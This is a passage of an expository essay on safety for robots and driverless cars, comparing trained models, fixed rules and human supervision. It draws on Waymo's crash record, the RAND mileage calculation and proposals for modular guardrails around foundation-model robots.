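Developers can also automate the search for rare failures. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a procedure in which one model alters an ordinary task to provoke a mistake, the robot's model responds, and a third model judges the response. One altered task asked the robot's model to point at a flavour of crisps that was not in the picture. Training on examples from this process made such hallucinations less common. The search is limited to the tasks the first model can generate, so it may miss dangers that neither that model nor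 the judging model would recognise.

### Where training falls short

Training data contains few catastrophes because people try to avoid them. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that their critic needs many examples of situations that are close to unsafe, which are hard to collect where unsafe events are very rare. A simulator can supply more examples, but only of the kinds someone thought to include.

Even small changes in appearance can weaken what a model has learned. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the colours in the simulator, the cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 3.1. That was still far below FLaRe's 12.4, so most of the benefit remained. In one setting, ShieldVLA's cost fell under new colours and lighting, but in another, the two changes together raised it from 6.9 to 10.7. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) found that more diverse training data leads to safer movements, though the models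 it tested still struggled to complete their tasks.

Developers can also choose the wrong score. SafeVLA's costs count violations without weighting them by severity, so a robot that scrapes along a door for ten steps can incur a cost of 10, while one that knocks a knife off a table incurs 1. A policy that stops scraping the door but starts knocking off the knife therefore improves its score. A score can also make a robot too cautious. When Tayal and Nambi replaced their detailed margin with a simple collision signal, the arm's cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2, but its success rate fell from 45% to 25%. They attribute this to the critic treating harmless situations as dangerous.

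Retraining can damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because the new examples change parameters that those skills also use. To guard against this, Jindal and colleagues mixed their 200 examples into the model's other training data, and Fan and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters. Both teams then checked that their model had kept its main skill. Rare skills are much harder to check. Waymo has not said that retraining caused its school bus fault, but its pre-release tests did not prevent an update from breaking behaviour that had worked.

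The most basic limitation of training is that it makes dangerous commands less likely but does not block them. Hu and colleagues object that reinforcement learning usually makes safety a soft objective, which the model can trade against others. The finished model does not check its commands against a limit before issuing them. ShieldVLA's critic, for example, is not used after training. In Fan and colleagues' tabletop tests, excessive force typically lasted for only one control step, so a single bad output in an otherwise good run can break something.

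### Rules and corrections as training material

If software can calculate a rule, engineers can use it both to train a model and to constrain the model at runtime. Fan and colleagues used limits on force and tilt to label runs for training. The same limits could also work as a runtime filter on the retrained model.

The two uses support each other. Suppose a filter has to correct 50 of every 1,000 actions, and retraining reduces this to 5. The robot is then interrupted far less often, and the filter still corrects the remaining 5. Developers can also use the filter's records to see where the model needs more training. Training can also compensate for a filter's side effects. Huang and colleagues showed this with retrained robot arms that learned to carry on after the filter had pushed them off course.

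Operating limits can protect people while a model is still learning to behave safely. Axios reports that before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin, Elon Musk said they would drive only in the parts of the city the company considered safest and would avoid any intersection they might not handle well. Once the cars can handle an intersection, Tesla can allow them to use it without changing the other rules.

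Human corrections need more care than rules because they contain human mistakes. The remote agent's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin affected one car. If a company had added that answer to its training data without review, its whole fleet could have learned to drive past stopped school buses.

It is harder to check why a supervisor made no correction. Uber's supervisor in Tempe made none until the last moment because she was watching a television show. Unless developers also record where the supervisor was looking, they cannot tell approval from inattention, and they may treat every stretch of driving without an intervention as an example of good driving.

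## Do rules and supervision scale worse than training?

A company that doubles its fleet does not have to retrain its driving model, but it may need twice as many remote agents. This is the simplest argument that training scales better than rules and supervision, and it omits much of what growth involves. A larger fleet also encounters new kinds of hazard, its faults affect more vehicles, and the company has to satisfy regulators that it is safe. The table compares training, rules and supervision on five things a company could measure.

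| Measure | Hard-coded rules | Supervision | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more machine | Free to copy as software; sensors and brakes for each machine, surveys for each site | One attending supervisor per machine, or about 34 minutes of a remote agent's time per car per day | Free to copy to an identical machine; extra examples for a different one |
| Cost of one more kind of hazard | Nothing if a limit on speed, force or distance already covers it; otherwise a new rule and a check against the old ones | Often just a new instruction to staff | New examples, retraining and a test of old skills |
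| Speed of correction | The same day for an operating limit, weeks for a change of priorities | Seconds for one car, if the agent answers correctly | Usually weeks or months |
| Many machines failing together | A software mistake affects every copy; hardware faults are mostly independent | Requests pile up in a shared queue | A faulty update affects every copy |
| Cost of proving safety | Low for simple limits, high for rules that depend on recognising something | High, because nobody can certify attention | Very high for rare accidents |

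The 34 minutes come from February 2026, when Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars.

### The case for training

Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November 2026, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. If the company reaches its target of 20,000, the same work on the driving model will serve more than four times as many cars. Supervision offers no such saving. The number of remote agents that a fleet keeps busy is

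agents = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per answer

A human agent needs at least a few seconds to look at a scene, so the time per answer can't shrink much. If the fleet grows fourfold, the staff must too, unless each car needs help less often.

Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen, though no company has published a rate. Companies can also reduce requests by means other than training. Waymo's main remedy after the San Francisco blackout, for example, was to give its cars information about power cuts.

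A stronger argument for training is that nobody can describe some hazards in a formula. One of the two recalls that Rivers reports covers cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An engineer can write the rule "obey a police officer" in one line, but cannot define numerically which arm movements mean "stop" or which driver the officer is addressing. A model can learn to recognize these from recorded examples, and the car cannot apply the written rule until the model has done so.

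Written rules also take more work as they accumulate, because engineers have to check each new one against the others. Tesla's approach is to teach cars to drive almost anywhere, partly to avoid this work. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to 15 American cities, its cars keep meeting situations they have "no script to handle".

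A larger fleet creates more work for remote agents, but it also helps training by supplying more rare events. Waymo says its cars drive more than four million miles a week, so its engineers can expect to see a hazard that occurs once in ten million miles about every two and a half weeks. With 20,000 cars, each driving as much as Waymo's cars did in February, the engineers would see it every two or three days. Waymo similarly says that, at its scale, its cars regularly encounter pedestrians who suddenly appear from behind parked cars.

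### What fixed limits do better

If a safety function limits a robot arm's push to 140 newtons, the limit holds whether the arm meets a hand, a cat or a newly released toy, even if nobody listed these things in advance. New hazards therefore don't each need a new rule if they do their damage through force, speed or closeness. Other kinds of hazard, such as hot coffee within a toddler's reach, do need their own rules.

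Training also requires more testing as the number of known hazards grows. Because retraining can damage old skills, developers have to test everything again before each release. If they add 200 hazards one at a time and test all the known ones after each addition, they run 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 sets of tests. That is close to the 19,900 pairs of rules in a rulebook of 200. The tests should still take less human work, because simulators can run them unattended, while people have to decide which of two conflicting rules takes priority. But tests only find damage to skills that somebody thought to test, and Waymo's tests did not catch the update that caused its cars to pass stopped school buses.

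Correcting what a car recognises can also take several attempts. Waymo returned to freeways in June 2026 with new software for construction zones. Its cars then drove into closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and a few days later three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. The company filed a recall on 19 November. Wilkins also reports that California has barred Waymo from its freeways, a rule that works even if the cars fail to recognise cones.

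That recall covered all 4,488 cars because they share the same fault. A company can limit how many cars a fault reaches by releasing an update to a few cars first, but this takes time. Suppose an update has a fault that causes one incident every million miles, and engineers need three incidents to notice it and two weeks to repair it. If the whole fleet has the update and drives four million miles a week, the first three incidents take less than a week, and about eight more happen during the repair. If only a twentieth of the fleet has it, less than one more happens during the repair on average, but the first three take 15 weeks. A company that releases updates this way loses much of the speed that makes fleet-wide updates attractive. A mistyped speed cap would spread as fast as a bad model, but an engineer can check a single number before release.

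### How many miles a proof takes

An engineer can test a force limit by pressing the arm against a measuring device, but showing that a learned driver rarely kills anyone takes an enormous amount of driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how much. At the time, Google's self-driving project had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles.

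Their starting point was the American death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, then *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. If cars are no safer than human drivers, a long enough run without a death becomes very unlikely. For 95% confidence, the run has to be so long that such cars would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

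(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need at least 12.5 years to show that their death rate is below that of human drivers. They would cover about 275 million miles in that time, which would be enough only if no one died. A single death, whoever caused it, would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

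Fleets have since grown enough to change part of that conclusion. At four million miles a week, Waymo's cars cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But they carry passengers through busy streets during those months, so the public takes the risk before the evidence is available.

The software also changes as the miles accumulate. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a system safety mailing list, Strigini pointed out that the calculation assumes the system and its use stay the same. The release behind the school bus recall was in wide use for about nine weeks at roughly two million miles a week, so it drove at most about 18 million miles, a fifteenth of the distance required. A company can argue that earlier miles still count for something because a new release mostly behaves like the old one, but that assumption fails when an update breaks something the software used to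 do correctly.

Steven Shladover, an engineer who has worked on automated transport for more than 50 years, calculates in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that American drivers set a standard of one fatal crash in about 3.6 million hours, or 411 years of continuous driving. Complex software rarely runs that long without a serious failure. He concludes that driving software can't depend entirely on machine learning and needs explicit guardrails as well.

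### Waymo's crash record

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo (2026) updated its comparison with human drivers on 24 September. It covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
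|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, regardless of who caused them or who was injured. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways, and are weighted toward the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, compared with 82%.

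With only three serious crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%, even if the expected figure of 58 is exactly right. A June update from Waymo (2026) gave 94%, and the difference from 95% could easily be chance. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. It has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. It reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are a useful substitute for miles, but old crash records contain only the mistakes that people make, so they don't include failures like a robotaxi pulling over with a pedestrian underneath it.

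*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the main result. The researchers filtered the robotaxi reports without adjusting the human figures. They read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles, they judged 78% too minor to report. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the rest, in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

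The crash details are consistent with Waymo's cars driving more carefully than the people around them. The cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

The results also vary between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. For San Francisco, Waymo's comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies count different crashes, but their different benchmarks probably explain part of the gap. IIHS compared the cars with drivers in the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive and people crash more often.

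Another objection is that many of the cars are empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a Waymo car with nobody inside, and Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's California miles carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that deploy an airbag have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for injuries overall.

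Other critics accept the crash figures but think they leave out too much. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue that removing the driver removed a safeguard as well as a risk. They describe passengers whom a human driver would have helped. In its first nine months in Austin, Waymo called the emergency services nearly 99 times about passengers who had passed out or couldn't get out of the car. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's figures include crashes into stalled robotaxis, but not the delays those robotaxis cause to ambulances. Companies should report such delays, though it would take a great many to outweigh 841 fewer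 injury crashes.

### Why training cannot take all the credit

Waymo's cars rely mostly on learned models, but their crash record doesn't prove that training works. In Claims Journal's *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh attributes some of their advantage to the fact that they don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as the researchers know, don't speed. A car programmed entirely by hand would have the same advantages. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, with some overlap. Teoh and colleagues add that beating a benchmark that includes impaired and aggressive drivers does not make a car safe.

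Operating limits have helped too. The five areas get almost no snow, and the comparison excludes freeways, where the cars drove into closed lanes. Waymo also designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, and an onboard layer checks their planned paths. Remote agents help with scenes the software can't resolve, and Waymo says this is part of why it has been able to scale safely.

To separate the contributions of training, rules and supervision, Waymo could publish how often its validation layer rejects a path and how often a human agent's answer changes what a car does. It could also replay recorded trips in simulation with each safeguard switched off, a test that should not be run on public streets. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on robot arms and found that neither the filter nor the new training was enough alone. Until such figures exist, the record shows that the combination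 works but not how much each part contributes.

### Does safety belong inside the model?

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that these robots will always need separate safeguards, however well their models are trained. Foundation models are large models with broad training, such as the vision-language-action models that control robot arms. The paper divides the robots' safety into three parts: action safety, which means staying within physical limits; decision safety, which means choosing sensible actions, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove; and human-centred safety, which means behaving in ways that people can predict and trust.

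A force limit can't recognise the stove, and a model that can is usually too slow to prevent a collision. Kim and colleagues therefore propose two gates. A decision gate checks the plan and can reject it or ask the user for clarification, and an action gate adjusts or blocks commands before they reach the motors. The robot's main model can't bypass either gate. The gates share no parameters or training objectives with that model, so engineers can test and update them separately.

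In the paper's best example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. If the decision gate applies a fixed rule against hot objects near children, the robot freezes while still holding the pan. Kim and colleagues propose that the monitoring software convert the danger into a minimum distance that the action gate can enforce, such as 1 metre from the child rather than the usual 0.3 metres. The robot can then slow down, go round the child and put the pan somewhere safe.

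The opposing view is that developers should build safety into the model, through human feedback, written principles or safety training from the beginning. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this can greatly improve a model's usual behaviour. They underplay the fact that a gate can only reject bad plans, and that proposing a good one takes a model that understands why hot pans are dangerous around children. They reply that no training covers everything, partly because real data contains so few catastrophes. If training is the only safeguard, nothing checks the model's decision before it reaches the motors when the model does fail.

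This reply is convincing for physical limits, because barrier filters prevented many collisions that trained robot models would otherwise have caused. It is weaker for decisions, because the gate that recognises a hot stove will probably be another foundation model. Kim and colleagues admit that models from different companies may share training data and so make the same mistakes.

Suppose a robot's model proposes something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, and the gate misses one dangerous proposal in 100. If their errors are unrelated, one task in 100,000 goes wrong. But if half of the model's dangerous proposals come from an error that the gate also makes, about one task in 2,000 goes wrong, so the gate only halves the risk. A safeguard outside the model adds little protection unless it also works differently from the model, as a laser scanner or a force limit does.

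"Necessary" is also a strong word for a paper that relies on worked examples and reports no experiments. A model that failed rarely enough would not need a gate, but a developer would have to demonstrate that low failure rate over hundreds of millions of miles, or millions of robot hours, and repeat the test after each retraining. The best argument for separate safeguards may therefore be that they are practical to test.

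### AI-written proofs

Formal proofs about software may be getting easier to produce. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program has a stated property for every input, not just the tested ones. It has traditionally required years of expert work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI models that write machine-checkable proofs could sharply reduce this work. Such a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

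That property is narrow, but it matters for robots because a runtime filter that crashes stops protecting people, and a proof can rule out one common cause of such crashes. If AI also makes it much less work to verify that a filter's code matches its equations, manufacturers could verify far more of their safety software, and a computer could repeat the check after every change. Proof software might also search a rulebook for situations in which a car can't obey two rules at once, so that people would have to settle only the conflicts that can actually happen.

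Learned policies would benefit less from proofs, because a proof needs an exact statement and nobody can define "pedestrian" exactly in terms of camera pixels. AI does make training cheaper in other ways, such as by generating images of dangerous scenes, but more examples do not reduce the 275 million miles of driving needed to demonstrate safety.

Nor can a proof correct a wrong assumption about the world, such as how hard a car can brake on a wet road.
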